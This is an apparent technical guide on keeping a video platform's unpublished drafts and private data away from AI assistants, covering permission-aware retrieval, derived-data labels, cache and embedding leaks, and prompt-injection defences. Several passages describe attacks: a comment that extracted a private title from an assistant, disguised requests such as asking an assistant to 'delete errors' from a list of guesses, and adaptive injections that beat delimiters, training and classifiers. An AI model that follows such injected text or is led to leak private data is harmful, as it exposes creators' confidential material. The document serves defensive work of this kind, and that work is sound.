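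The name shown beside a team member's comment isn't enough to decide whether to trust it. According to YouTube's help page on channel permissions, when team members act publicly for a channel, the action appears under the channel's name, so viewers can't see whether the owner or a new editor wrote a reply. The platform should identify the writer by the signed-in account and update that record after every edit, so that a stranger who claims in a comment to be the editor gains no extra trust.

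A stranger's comment may have influenced a suggested reply that now appears under the channel's name. Approval can justify raising the trust level of data, a step known as *endorsement*, but only if the person approving it really read it. If somebody approved a reply at a glance, it is safer to keep the stranger in the set of possible writers.

### Why team roles matter

So far "the creator" has mostly stood for one person, but a channel may have a large team. YouTube offers several roles below the owner. Managers and editors can see all the channel's data. A limited editor can do the same work as an editor but can't see revenue. A subtitle editor can change subtitles on eligible videos and isn't supposed to see the rest of the channel's data.

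In 2025 that last restriction failed. In *Exploiting YouTube's Permission Model*, prakhar0x01 describes how a person with the subtitle editor role could open the Subtitles tab in YouTube Studio and find the channel's private videos, including ones nobody had shared with them. A modified request to one of YouTube's internal services also returned the channel's total viewing figures. prakhar0x01 gives the example of a technology company that hires someone to caption old videos while a confidential product launch sits on the same channel. Google received the report in April, paid $500 in July and fixed the flaw in August. The only public account is the researcher's, but the payment suggests Google agreed the problem was real.

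The flaw did not involve AI, but an assistant could easily recreate it. If a developer gives the assistant access to all the channel's data and lets anyone on the team use it, a subtitle editor could ask what the channel earned last month. Ordinary software has to enforce its restrictions on every page and every internal service, and YouTube missed at least one. A chat assistant makes all of that data available through one text box, so it should fetch only what the person asking may see. It also has to account for who will see the answer. If team members share a conversation, the assistant has to leave out a revenue figure even when the owner requests it, because the whole group will see the answer.

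### Thumbnails, transcripts and other derived data

*Derived data* is anything computed from an original, such as a thumbnail, a transcript, a summary or an entry in a search index. It should inherit the original's label, because it can reveal much of what the original contains. *Stealing Your Private YouTube Videos, One Frame at a Time* (2021), by the security researcher David Schütz (xdavidhu), demonstrates this.

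Schütz uploaded a private video to one test account and tried to access it from another. YouTube's main site blocked every attempt. He then tried Google Ads, which advertisers use to place ads on YouTube. Its Moments feature let advertisers mark a point in a video, such as when a logo appeared, and displayed a small image of that point. To get the image, the browser sent Google the video's identifier and a time in milliseconds. When Schütz substituted the private video's identifier, Google sent back a frame from it.

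Nothing limited Schütz to one frame, so he wrote a short program that requested a frame for every 33 milliseconds of video and joined the results into a moving picture. The three seconds in his demonstration would take about 90 requests. The result had no sound and low resolution, and an attacker would have needed to know the video's identifier. Even so, Google raised the report to a high priority, paid him $5,000 and switched Moments off in January 2020. When the feature came back, it checked whether the user had access to the video.

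The video itself stayed protected, but the thumbnail service produced new data from it and handed that data out without applying the video's restrictions. Schütz blamed the boundary between two products, whose teams each know their own system best. AI features cross many such boundaries, because one team may produce transcripts, another build the search index, and a third run the assistant. If the label travels with the data, the team that runs the assistant doesn't have to know how the other teams' systems work.

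A model's output is derived data too. Girrens and Wang apply this strictly, treating a summary of an untrustworthy email as untrustworthy, however neutral it sounds. Otherwise an attacker could get an instruction past the rules by having a model rephrase it. Likewise, a summary of a draft is as private as the draft.

Information can leak without being copied. Denning's example is a line of program code that sets *b* to zero if *a* is zero. If *b* started out as something else, anyone who later looks at *b* can tell whether *a* was zero, even if the program never changed *b*. She called this an *implicit flow*. A refusal that confirms a draft exists leaks information in the same way. The labels that Costa and colleagues use don't stop such leaks. The researchers decided that blocking every implicit flow would make agents too restricted to be useful, and accepted that an observer may learn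 a little from an agent's choices.

### When a video changes visibility

Labels have to change because creators make videos to publish them. Some early accounts of military security assumed that labels never change, which is known as the *tranquility principle*. McLean (1987) pointed out that Bell and LaPadula's model doesn't include this principle, and that a system that allowed no exceptions to it would be too restrictive. But if any software can lower a label on request, the two rules protect nothing. Changing a label should therefore count as a consequential action under the action rule, so that only people with the right role, and never a comment, can cause it.

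Publishing a video is the most familiar case of *declassification*, a deliberate, authorised decision to let restricted data reach a wider audience. The decision covers the finished video and its title, description and subtitles. It doesn't cover the rejected titles, the scene the creator cut on a lawyer's advice, or the conversation in which the assistant criticised an earlier version. If a system marks everything connected with the video as public, its AI features can use all of that to answer viewers' questions. The system should therefore record which version each piece of derived data came from, so that a transcript of the third cut stays private when the creator publishes the fifth.

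A creator may want to release only a small part of a secret, such as whether a new video is coming this week. Costa and colleagues add the type of an answer to its label, so that a rule can be less strict about "yes or no" answers than about free text. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, and a choice among eight options reveals at most three. But someone who can choose and ask twenty yes-or-no questions could in principle single out one title among a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), so the number of answers needs a limit as well.

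Many label changes are scheduled. A scheduled video is private until its release time, and YouTube's members-first videos are available to paying members before everyone else. Code should check the video's current status rather than infer it from a date. The date on a YouTube watch page follows Pacific time, so a program that compares it with a clock in another time zone could release a transcript hours too early.

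Making data more private can itself reveal information. In Sandhu's example, a program with access to secrets reclassifies an unclassified file as secret. People without clearance see the file disappear, and the program can use the disappearance as a signal. On a video platform, an automated tool might read a draft about a new phone and hide the channel's review of the old one. Regular viewers would notice, and some would guess why. The same change is safe if the decision to make it doesn't depend on anything secret.

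Making a video completely private is harder than publishing it. In July 2021, YouTube switched unlisted videos from before 2017 to private unless their owners opted out, because their links were easier to discover than those of newer videos. Old links and embedded players stopped working. YouTube hid the comments but kept them. Comments often quote or describe a video, so an assistant with its own index of comments could still reveal the video's contents after the video became private.

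A label saved with a copy can go out of date in the same way. When Girrens and Wang's system reuses a stored result, it restores the label the result had when it was saved. This stops untrustworthy data from gaining trust over time, but it doesn't account for a source that has since become more private. If the assistant summarised a public video on Monday and the owner made the video private on Tuesday, the summary would still count as public on Wednesday. A safer design stores a reference to each source and works out the label again whenever someone asks for the data.

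In February 2025 the security company Lasso reported that Microsoft's Copilot could still return material from thousands of projects that their owners had switched from public to private on GitHub, a service that hosts software code. GitHub itself correctly refused access, but Copilot could draw on copies that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had saved while the projects were public. One of the projects was Lasso's own, which had briefly been public by mistake.

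A video platform has more control than GitHub did, because it hosts the videos and runs the assistant. When an owner makes a video private, the platform can immediately stop its assistants from using anything derived from it, then delete the transcripts, index entries and saved answers it no longer needs. It can't recall copies that viewers or outside search engines made while the video was public. If a competitor has already watched an unreleased video, the creator has no remedy comparable to a software company replacing a password that was briefly exposed.

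## Building a viewer-facing assistant that cannot reach private data

Labels specify which records a viewer may read. The software has to apply them before it assembles the model's context, so that drafts never reach the viewer-facing assistant.

### Whose permissions a request uses

Large online services usually read their databases through their own accounts, which can read far more data than any single user can. If a viewer-facing assistant searches a channel through such an account, any viewer can use that access by asking a question.

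Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, described an early case of this mistake, a "nearly true story" from the computing company Tymshare. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. When one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. Hardy's preferred remedy was the *capability*, a reference to a file that carries its own permission. A program that receives one from a user can do no more with the file than the user could. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later formally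 defined what it means for a program to be free of this flaw and related that definition to integrity, the half of a label that records who may have influenced something.

A viewer-facing assistant cannot reach a creator's private data if each search runs with the viewer's own permissions. The platform's server takes the viewer's identity from the signed-in session and attaches it to every search and tool request. The model chooses the search words but has no field for naming an account, so a viewer who claims to be the channel's editor can change only the search words.

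The check also belongs on the server. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested a system that several organisations share. Permission checks stopped leaks even when the user's own app ran the cycle of searching and answering, but a modified app could skip the checks. Moving the cycle to the server prevented this, but added about three seconds per answer and roughly halved throughput under heavy load.

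Current models don't reliably follow an instruction to confirm, before opening a record, that the person asking may see it, although giving the model broad access and relying on such an instruction would be simpler. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of workplace agents, GPT-6.2 Astra read data before it was entitled to in 13.9% of runs on tasks that required permission first, and Gemini 4 Neon did so in 36.1%. A checklist brought Astra's rate to zero, so the model could apply the rule when reminded. On a public platform, though, some viewers will look for wording that makes the model skip the checklist. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues for making such decisions deterministically, outside the language model.

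The person asking a question may have broader permissions than the people who will see the reply. If a paying member asks a question in the public chat of a live stream, most of the people who see the reply aren't entitled to members-only material. Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* describes the same gap in workplace assistants, where code checks the person who asks but not the other people who see the output. The search should use only the permissions shared by everyone who can see the reply.

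### Where the search checks permission

Assistants usually search by meaning. Software cuts each document into passages, and a model converts each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. An *index* organises the embeddings for fast lookup. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and returns the *k* closest passages. Nothing in that calculation concerns permission, so a safe search needs a second condition. Arceo and Narsing write it as

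{ *d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit }

where *D* is the collection, *q* the question, θ the threshold for relevance, and *P* the policy that decides whether user *u* may read document *d*.

In their experiment, three departments shared 300 invented documents on overlapping topics, and the researchers tested 300 questions from one department about another's material. Without the permission condition, 98–100% of the questions returned at least one forbidden passage, while none did with it. Of 90 further questions containing injected instructions, 62–80% retrieved forbidden passages without the condition and none did with it, because the condition does not depend on the prompt. It added about 19 milliseconds to answers that take seconds. The protection requires correct labels and a server that no attacker controls.

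The easiest design to build is a filter that runs after retrieval. *RAG Authorization*, a guide from OpenFGA, a project that makes permission software, describes a search that collects candidate passages and code that then checks whether the user can view each one. Only the passages that pass go to the model. If the filter works, the model receives no private text. But the search has already passed private text to other software, and it may end up in a log, an error report or a second model that reorders the results.

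*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 papers on protecting such systems and concludes that late permission checks are far riskier than early ones. It cites an experiment by Namboothiri in which retrieving first and filtering afterwards exposed forbidden passages in 86.1% of ordinary queries. This exposure is inside the system and is not yet a leak to the user, but it leaves only one filter between the passage and the model, which is why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this design "insufficient alone".

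Late filtering can also miss most of the useful results. Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many passages as they needed and then removed the forbidden ones. This found all of the best permitted matches in a store of 100 passages, 10% of them in a store of 1,000, and 0.2% in a store of 50,000. A channel whose passages are mostly public would usually lose far less, except on questions about upcoming videos, where the closest matches are likely to be drafts.

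Filtering inside the database keeps forbidden passages away from the assistant's other software. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) simulated bugs in an application's own filter and found that 2 of 1,000 queries leaked data, and none did when the database did the filtering. The researchers chose the bugs, so the 0.2% rate doesn't show how often real bugs leak data. A stronger reason to filter in the database is that it can apply a single rule to every query, whereas a programmer can forget a filter in one of many places in an application.

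A database may apply a query's filter after the search rather than before it. According to *Building An Integrated Vector Database System in PostgreSQL* (2026), pgvector, which adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database, checks the filter only on the rows it fetches after scanning the index. The database still drops forbidden rows before the assistant's code receives them, so their text stays private, but the search may miss permitted ones. Arceo and Narsing, by contrast, recommend pgvector as a store that can filter while it searches.

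Either kind of filter needs a reliable label to check. Having a model infer access from someone's role is a poor substitute. Liu and colleagues report that a learned filter had an F1 score (which balances false alarms against misses) of 0.89, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

Keeping public and private passages in separate indexes reduces the reliance on filters. The viewer-facing assistant's account can open only the index of public passages, so a forgotten filter exposes no drafts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this as strong protection for the most sensitive material, but it also lists drawbacks: storage is duplicated, the number of indexes multiplies with the combinations of permissions, and results from several indexes have to be merged.

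This overhead is modest for a single channel. Suppose it has 900 public passages, 80 for members and 20 private ones. If each audience had an index of everything it may read, the three indexes would hold 900, 980 and 1,000 passages, for a total of 2.88 times the original collection. If each passage instead goes into one index according to its label, the system stores it only once. The assistant searches the public index for most viewers, and both the public and members' indexes for a paying member.

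Mixed indexes have a cost of their own, which Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, express as an inflation factor:

λ = ⌈passages in the index ÷ passages in it that this reader may see⌉

The search has to consider about λ times as many candidates to find the same permitted results. For a public viewer of this channel, λ is ⌈1,000 ÷ 900⌉ = 2, but if only 100 of the passages were public, it would be 10. Han and colleagues' own method groups passages by who may read them, then copies or merges groups to make searches fast within a storage limit. Merging can put forbidden passages back into an index that a reader searches. The method still filters them out, so merging is sensible when the aim is speed, but a platform should not merge published material with unpublished material.

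Separate indexes fail when a record is in the wrong one. A faulty copying job may add a draft to the public index, or a delayed one may leave a video there after its owner has made it private. To catch such mistakes, code can check each video's current status just before its text enters the context. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the example of an insurance company that combines all these methods by filtering by label during the search, filtering again afterwards, and keeping its most restricted class of documents in a separate store.

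### One question under each design

A viewer asks when the next episode of a series comes out. The channel has three relevant records:

- The public description of Episode 6 reads: "Episode 7 arrives this winter."
- The transcript of a members-only video reads: "Episode 7 comes out on 18 December."
- A private production note reads: "Episode 7, 'The Quarry', moved to 8 January."

Suppose the search fetches two passages and ranks the private note first, the members' transcript second and the public description third. Each context begins with the same instruction, "Answer from the records below, or say that you don't know", and the same question, "When does the next episode come out?" The table shows the records that follow.

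| Design | Context of a viewer who isn't a member | Context of a paying member |
|---|---|---|
| One index, with an added instruction to keep private records secret | "Episode 7, 'The Quarry', moved to 8 January." "Episode 7 comes out on 18 December." | The same two records |
| One index, filtered after retrieval | No records | "Episode 7 comes out on 18 December." |
| One index, filtered during the search | "Episode 7 arrives this winter." | "Episode 7 comes out on 18 December." "Episode 7 arrives this winter." |
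| Separate indexes | "Episode 7 arrives this winter." | "Episode 7 comes out on 18 December." "Episode 7 arrives this winter." |

In the first design, the date and title stay secret only if the model follows its instructions. Late filtering protects both but gives the non-member a worse answer than necessary, because the two restricted records took both places and the public one was not retrieved.

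That gap also leaks a little information. If the creator deleted the private note, the public description would move up to second place and survive the filter. The answer would change from "I don't know" to "this winter" because of a record the viewer isn't allowed to read. A viewer could ask about many subjects and note where public information goes missing. The design therefore lacks *noninterference*, the property that changing the secret data changes nothing an unauthorised person can observe. Fetching more passages makes such gaps rarer, but enough drafts on one subject could still fill every place.

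With separate indexes, the viewer's context stays identical when the creator rewrites or deletes the private note. Engineers can check this by comparing contexts, without judging the model's answers. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) takes this approach with saved memories, scoring the exact context that each model call receives.

The paying member gets a date that is no longer right. This is a drawback of noninterference, since an assistant that corrected the date would reveal the private note. The creator can correct the error by telling members about the delay. A creator-facing assistant, which may read both records, could point out the conflict.

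A search that returns only permitted records can still expose private data if the system then follows links from those records. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes this problem in systems that store facts as a network. If the code checks permission for the first result but not for the records linked to it, another user's facts enter the context and look just like permitted ones. On a channel, the public record of Episode 6 might have a "next episode" link to the draft of Episode 7. The code has to check permission for every record it reaches, including those it reaches through links.

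### Running a program once for each audience

The formal version of two separate assistants comes from research on web browsers. Devriese and Piessens (2010), in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, considered a script on a webmail page that copies the text of an email into the address of an image, the same exit that the EchoLeak researchers used 15 years later. Detecting every such leak by analysing or monitoring a program is impossible in general without also rejecting some safe programs. Devriese and Piessens instead run the whole program once for each security level, under these rules:

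- A run may send output only to channels at its own level.
- A run gets real input only from channels at or below its own level. In place of anything higher, it gets a fixed default value.
- If reading an input has an effect outside the program, such as asking the user to confirm something, the run at that input's level does it once and the higher runs reuse the reply.

In the webmail example, the public run requests the image, but the image's address contains the word "undefined" in place of the email's text. The secret run has the text but can't request the image. No information escapes, even though neither run contains code to detect attacks.

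The method is provably safe because a public run never receives a secret, so its output depends only on public inputs and fixed defaults. Devriese and Piessens also prove that if a program already had noninterference, including in whether and when it finishes, the method doesn't change the output of its completed runs. According to *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020), every known way of securing programs without changing the behavior of safe ones relies on running them more than once.

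A platform with separate assistants for viewers and creators applies this method at two levels, or three if members have their own material. In the viewers' run, the drafts folder defaults to an empty list whether or not any drafts exist, so the reply can't confirm that there are any.

The proof covers a simple programming language with no randomness, whereas a language model chooses its words partly at random. The argument carries over if that randomness doesn't depend on anything secret. The viewer-facing assistant draws its answer *y* from

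p(*y* | *i*, *q*, *r*)

where *i* stands for the instructions, *q* for the viewer's question and *r* for the records the viewer may read. The draft is no longer to the right of the bar. The model's weights don't appear there either, because the formula assumes that they contain nothing secret.

Devriese and Piessens expected the method to multiply running time or memory by the number of levels, although running the copies in parallel could sometimes make a program faster. A chat assistant avoids most of this overhead because an answer to a viewer has a single audience, and the platform only has to do the run for that audience. However, the platform has to maintain two sets of instructions, tools and indexes.

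Creators sometimes release secrets, and Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Secure Multi-Execution* extends the method to allow this, which is called declassification. A platform can handle the simplest cases outside the model. When the creator decides to announce the new date, the software adds "Episode 7 comes out on 8 January" to the public records and leaves the title in the private note. The viewers' run then reads the date like any other public fact.

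### Shared parts that undo the separation

Two assistants with separate indexes may still run on the same model. Arceo and Narsing's design does this to save money. Their guarantee covers only what enters the context. It explicitly excludes leaks through timing and caches, and anything the model learned in training.

*Fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can put drafts into the model itself. A platform might do this to make suggested replies sound more like the creator. The drafts' contents are then spread through the model's weights without labels, so a search filter can't hold them back. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got the language model GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word, including some that appeared in only one training document. They studied original training on web pages, so their results don't show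 how often a model fine-tuned on drafts would do the same. But the results do show that a platform can't assume a model won't memorise something mentioned only once. The safe course is to train any model that viewers can reach only on material that viewers may read. Published videos and replies should be enough to imitate a creator's style.

A program trained for the purpose can turn embeddings back into text, even though they look like meaningless numbers. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which such a program rebuilt passages with a BLEU score of 83, where 100 is an exact match in wording. A form of encryption that still allowed searching cut the score to 12. Because an embedding can reveal its source text, a draft's embedding keeps the draft's label, like other derived data. Viewers don't normally receive embeddings, so the main risks are outside suppliers that store them and features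 that expose them by mistake.

Many vector stores only mark an embedding as deleted and keep it until they next rebuild the index. In another experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, attackers recovered part of the text from these leftover embeddings, scoring 0.207 on a scale where 1 is a full match. Changing the encryption keys on a schedule reduced the score to zero. When a creator makes a video private, the platform should rebuild the index or destroy the key.

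Some researchers instead separate audiences within the embeddings, applying a different mathematical transformation, such as a rotation, for each access policy. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) notes that this approach is attractive because the search relies less on access labels and several policies can share one system. But as its title says, keeping groups apart in a search doesn't by itself keep their contents secret.

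Caching can reveal one user's prompt to another through response times. Many services save computation by storing the model's intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reusing them when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the later answer starts sooner. Someone who can send a guess at another user's prompt and time the response may therefore learn whether the guess was right. In 2025, Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford University tested commercial providers and found seven, including OpenAI, that shared these caches between customers.

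On a video platform this attack would often fail, because the viewer-facing assistant's prompt begins with its own instructions, so a viewer's text could never match the start of a creator's prompt. Using the same template for both assistants would remove that protection. Caches of complete answers are more dangerous, since a viewer who asked a question resembling the creator's could receive the answer written for the creator. Keeping a separate cache for each audience prevents both problems. It also meets a condition Devriese and Piessens set for closing timing leaks, which is that a public run must never have to wait for a secret one.

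### Guarding private data that stays within reach

The alternative is to let the viewer-facing assistant read everything and use a guard to limit what it reveals. One index and one assistant are easier to maintain, and a guard seems adequate if it blocks the text of drafts.

Liu and colleagues tested a guard of that kind on 192 documents. It removed any stretch of an answer that matched eight consecutive words of a protected source. Without the guard, models copied 20-token passages in 64–89% of cases, and with it they copied none. But an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B. The guard matched only wording, so a model could still reveal a fact by rephrasing it. For example, "The Quarry opens the new year" would give away the title and roughly the date without repeating eight words of the production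 note.

Written rules for the model can cover meaning as well as wording. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested how well such rules withstand attacks. In one scenario, Jane's assistant knows Mark's psychiatric diagnosis, and Mark's former wife, Emily, wants it. When the assistant receives a request for information, its rules require it to check the sender's identity, ask Mark for consent and wait for his reply. Earlier attackers, who invented emergencies or impersonated Mark, had obtained only 1.9–3.0% of the protected items.

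Shim and colleagues got much further with ordinary requests that contained no prompt injection. They looked for requests that the model would not recognise as requests for information, so that the procedure never began:

- In the *collaborative workspace lure*, Emily shares a page of professional notes and invites the assistant to fill in its section. This drew out 52.2% of the protected items.
- In the *semantic obfuscation attack*, Emily lists true and false details about Mark and asks the assistant to delete the errors. The assistant writes nothing secret, but whatever it leaves on the page must be true. This revealed 75.6%.
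- In the *channel decoupling attack*, Emily asks by email for a one-word reply, while a shared page asks for the details. This drew out 43.8%.

A viewer could easily adapt the second attack to a channel by listing ten possible titles for Episode 7 and asking the assistant to remove the wrong ones from a fan site. An assistant that had never received the production note could only compare the list with public information.

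The researchers ran 105 scenarios three times each, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the assistant and another model judging what had leaked. Stricter rules didn't solve the problem. Under all three attacks, the assistant leaked less with a simpler set of instructions (13.3–54.7%) than with the strict procedure, and it still leaked 39.7–69.7% with a third version refined further by an automated search. The team repeated the shared-page attack on the strict procedure with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which leaked 59.2% and 61.9%. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of all of these and may recognise more of the disguised requests, but their rules would still work only if the model recognises that one applies.

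The team's own defence, FlowSeal, uses ordinary code to decide when to intercept the assistant's actions. The code records which protected records the assistant might have read and pauses every attempt to write or share. It allows messages to recipients on the owner's trusted list and refuses those to recipients on a blocked list. For anyone else, it passes the protected records and the proposed message to a separate model, which answers only "safe" or "blocked". That model doesn't see the conversation, so it never reads the story that misled the assistant.

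Across eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. The best rule-based defence, the simpler instructions, completed 75.9%, while the strict procedure completed only 44.7%. In a small trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack obtained 34.7% of the protected items from an assistant with a different model-based privacy check, and none from one with FlowSeal.

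FlowSeal comes with a proof of confidentiality, but the proof has an exception where it matters most. The code allows content *c* to go to destination *d* only if

label(*c*) ⊑ label(*d*) or declassify(*c*, *d*) = SAFE

Once the assistant has read a private record, everything it writes carries a label higher than an outsider's, so the first condition fails. Every message to an unknown recipient then depends on the second condition, the separate model's verdict. The theorem therefore guarantees that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an outsider "unless declassify(c,d) erroneously returns SAFE". The code ensures that the check runs, but the model's verdict can still be wrong.

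To measure how much depends on that verdict, the researchers made the check approve everything, and leaks under the shared-page attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. When they made it block everything, the assistant completed none of the harmless tasks. They acknowledge that the model can miss a paraphrase, and that an attacker might spread one fact over several messages that each look innocent.

A low leak rate is also less reassurance on a public platform than in a private office. The deletion attack still succeeded to some degree in 2.4% of runs against FlowSeal. If each attempt had that chance independently, 50 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

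1 − (1 − 0.024)^50 ≈ 70%.

Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, since an attempt that fails once may fail again for the same reason. But viewers can vary their questions and share what works. Shim and colleagues also leave prompt injection out of their threat model because, they argue, newer models and other tools handle it increasingly well. The threat model for a viewer-facing assistant has to include it, because anyone can type into the assistant.

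FlowSeal's caution also limits sharing that the owner would consent to if asked. In tests of such cases, it delivered the requested information 32.7% of the time, compared with 61.0–85.6% for the rule-based defences, mostly because the assistant asked for consent less often.

A guard brings these risks but little benefit when an assistant answers viewers' questions. If an answer depends on a fact in a draft, viewers shouldn't get it until the creator releases that fact, which can then go into the public index. A guard is more useful in a creator-facing assistant, which has to read drafts to do its job.

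## Telling the model that comments are not instructions

The easiest way to protect a creator-facing assistant is to change how the model treats comments. javoriuski, who used a comment to extract a video title from Ask Studio, called the fix "pretty straightforward" and suggested passing comments to the model with "clear role boundaries" so that it doesn't mistake them for system instructions.

YouTube may already have been telling the model that comments are not instructions. The researcher could see the assistant's answers but not the input YouTube's software assembled, so the successful comment doesn't show that comments were unmarked. Developers can mark comments as separate from instructions in several ways, but all of them leave the comments in the same context as the draft.

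### Marking comments as data

The simplest boundary is a pair of delimiters, one before the comments and one after. The developer tells the model that everything between them is material to summarise. A commenter who knew the closing delimiter could type it and then add text that looks like the developer's instructions, so the software should use random delimiters for each request or delete the delimiter from any comment that contains it.

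In 2024, Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed stronger versions called *spotlighting*. In one, the software replaces every space in the untrusted text with an unusual character, so that "loved the ending" becomes "loved^the^ending". Because the mark runs through the whole comment, the model doesn't have to track where the comment began. In another, the software encodes the comment as a string of letters and digits that the model decodes as it reads, although a weaker model may make mistakes in decoding it. In *prompt sandwiching*, a simpler method, the software repeats the creator's question after the comments so that the model reads the genuine request last.

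These methods work on any model because they only change its input, whereas *instruction ranking* changes the model itself. The developer gives each part of the context a role, such as system, user or tool result, and trains the model to follow the higher-ranking part, using examples in which a lower-ranking part contradicts it. A comment that arrives as a tool result ranks near the bottom, whoever its writer claims to be.

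Structured formats combine the two approaches. StruQ, a 2024 method, reserves special tokens to mark the boundary between instructions and data. Ordinary code removes those tokens from the data, so a stranger can't forge the boundary. StruQ then fine-tunes a model on examples where the data contains instructions and the correct answer ignores them. Meta SecAlign, from 2025, trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that ignores the injected instruction. In both methods, code guarantees at most that the boundary is genuine, and whether the model ignores instructions in the data still depends on training.

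### Screening comments and answers

A classifier can instead scan each comment for injected instructions before the assistant reads it, or check the assistant's answer before the creator sees it. Most such classifiers are small language models trained on a mix of harmless text and known attacks.

Classifiers have trouble detecting attacks in comments because viewers constantly give orders to the creator, such as "Make a part two", "pin this" and "tell your editor to fix the sound". Attacks are also rare. If 10 of 100,000 comments are attacks, a classifier that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other comments would catch nine attacks and flag about 1,000 innocent comments.

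Losing 1% of the comments is tolerable in a summary of audience opinion because it barely changes the main themes, whereas an email assistant that lost 1% of someone's messages would be too unreliable to use. A platform can therefore set a stricter threshold for comment summaries than an office product could. The platform should still let the creator see what the classifier removed, because a channel that teaches people about AI would lose many of its most relevant comments.

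Data Sentinel detects injected instructions by asking a separate model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the untrusted text. It treats a failure to repeat the key as a sign that the text has changed the model's task. MELON instead runs the assistant twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If both runs try the same tool call, the call probably came from the untrusted text rather than the user.

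### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Many of these methods looked excellent in their first tests, which mostly used fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against an attacker who knows the defence and has plenty of computing power, which is the usual standard in computer security. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

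In their automated attacks, a program proposes several attack texts, scores how close each came to succeeding, and uses the best to write the next batch. In the search version, a language model rewrites the most promising attempts. In the reinforcement-learning version, training also updates the attacking model's weights so that it gets better at writing attacks. The researchers also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

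With the fixed attacks that come with AgentDojo, the agent test mentioned earlier, success rates against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching were as low as 1%. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported 2% on the same test. The adaptive attacks did far better:

| Defence | Method | Success of the adaptive automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Delimiters | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeating the request | Over 95% |
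| StruQ | Structured format and training | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Second run with a hidden request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The researchers used different tests for different defences, so the figures can't be used to rank them. The spotlighting result is only for delimiters and doesn't establish how well the other two forms would have worked.

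The successful attacks show why the defences failed. One attack beat sandwiching by presenting the harmful action as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so repeating the user's request gave the model no reason to refuse. The model attacking StruQ learned to write in the style of a system instruction. It could not forge the reserved tokens, but ordinary words claiming authority were enough. The comment that fooled Ask Studio also claimed authority. One attack that got past a classifier read like a routine company policy on record-keeping.

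People did even better than the programs. On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants as a group succeeded in all of them. The contestants produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

The attackers had advantages that a commenter lacks. In the search attack on the classifiers, for example, they saw each classifier's confidence score after every attempt, while a stranger who comments on someone else's channel doesn't even see the assistant's answer. But Ask Studio is open to ordinary creators. An attacker can start a channel, comment on their own video, ask for a summary and revise the comment until it works, then post the final version on the target's channel. The context there will differ, so success isn't certain, but the attacker may have tested many drafts before the target receives the first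 hostile comment.

### Current models

The 2025 results are now partly out of date because developers have changed how they train their models. Nasr and colleagues noted that, in image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks had failed, and only training against attacks optimised during training had produced meaningful robustness. OpenAI now does something close to this second kind of training. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained through self-play to find attacks, which OpenAI uses to strengthen its other models before release. The company built it partly because its latest models were already scoring near the maximum on the usual robustness tests.

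OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the share of indirect injections the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This is the relevant figure for a comment summary, because indirect injections arrive in outside material, as comments do. When users tried to override higher-ranking instructions directly, Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the previous generation also failed more often when attacks came through tools and external content.

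One of OpenAI's tests resembles a comment section. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board full of posts containing instructions to misbehave, for instance by disclosing private information. The older GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

An outside test produced worse results. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, used 1,810 attacks from its contests, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The contests took place before Astra's release, so the writers had not adapted their attacks to it, and a determined attacker would probably do better.

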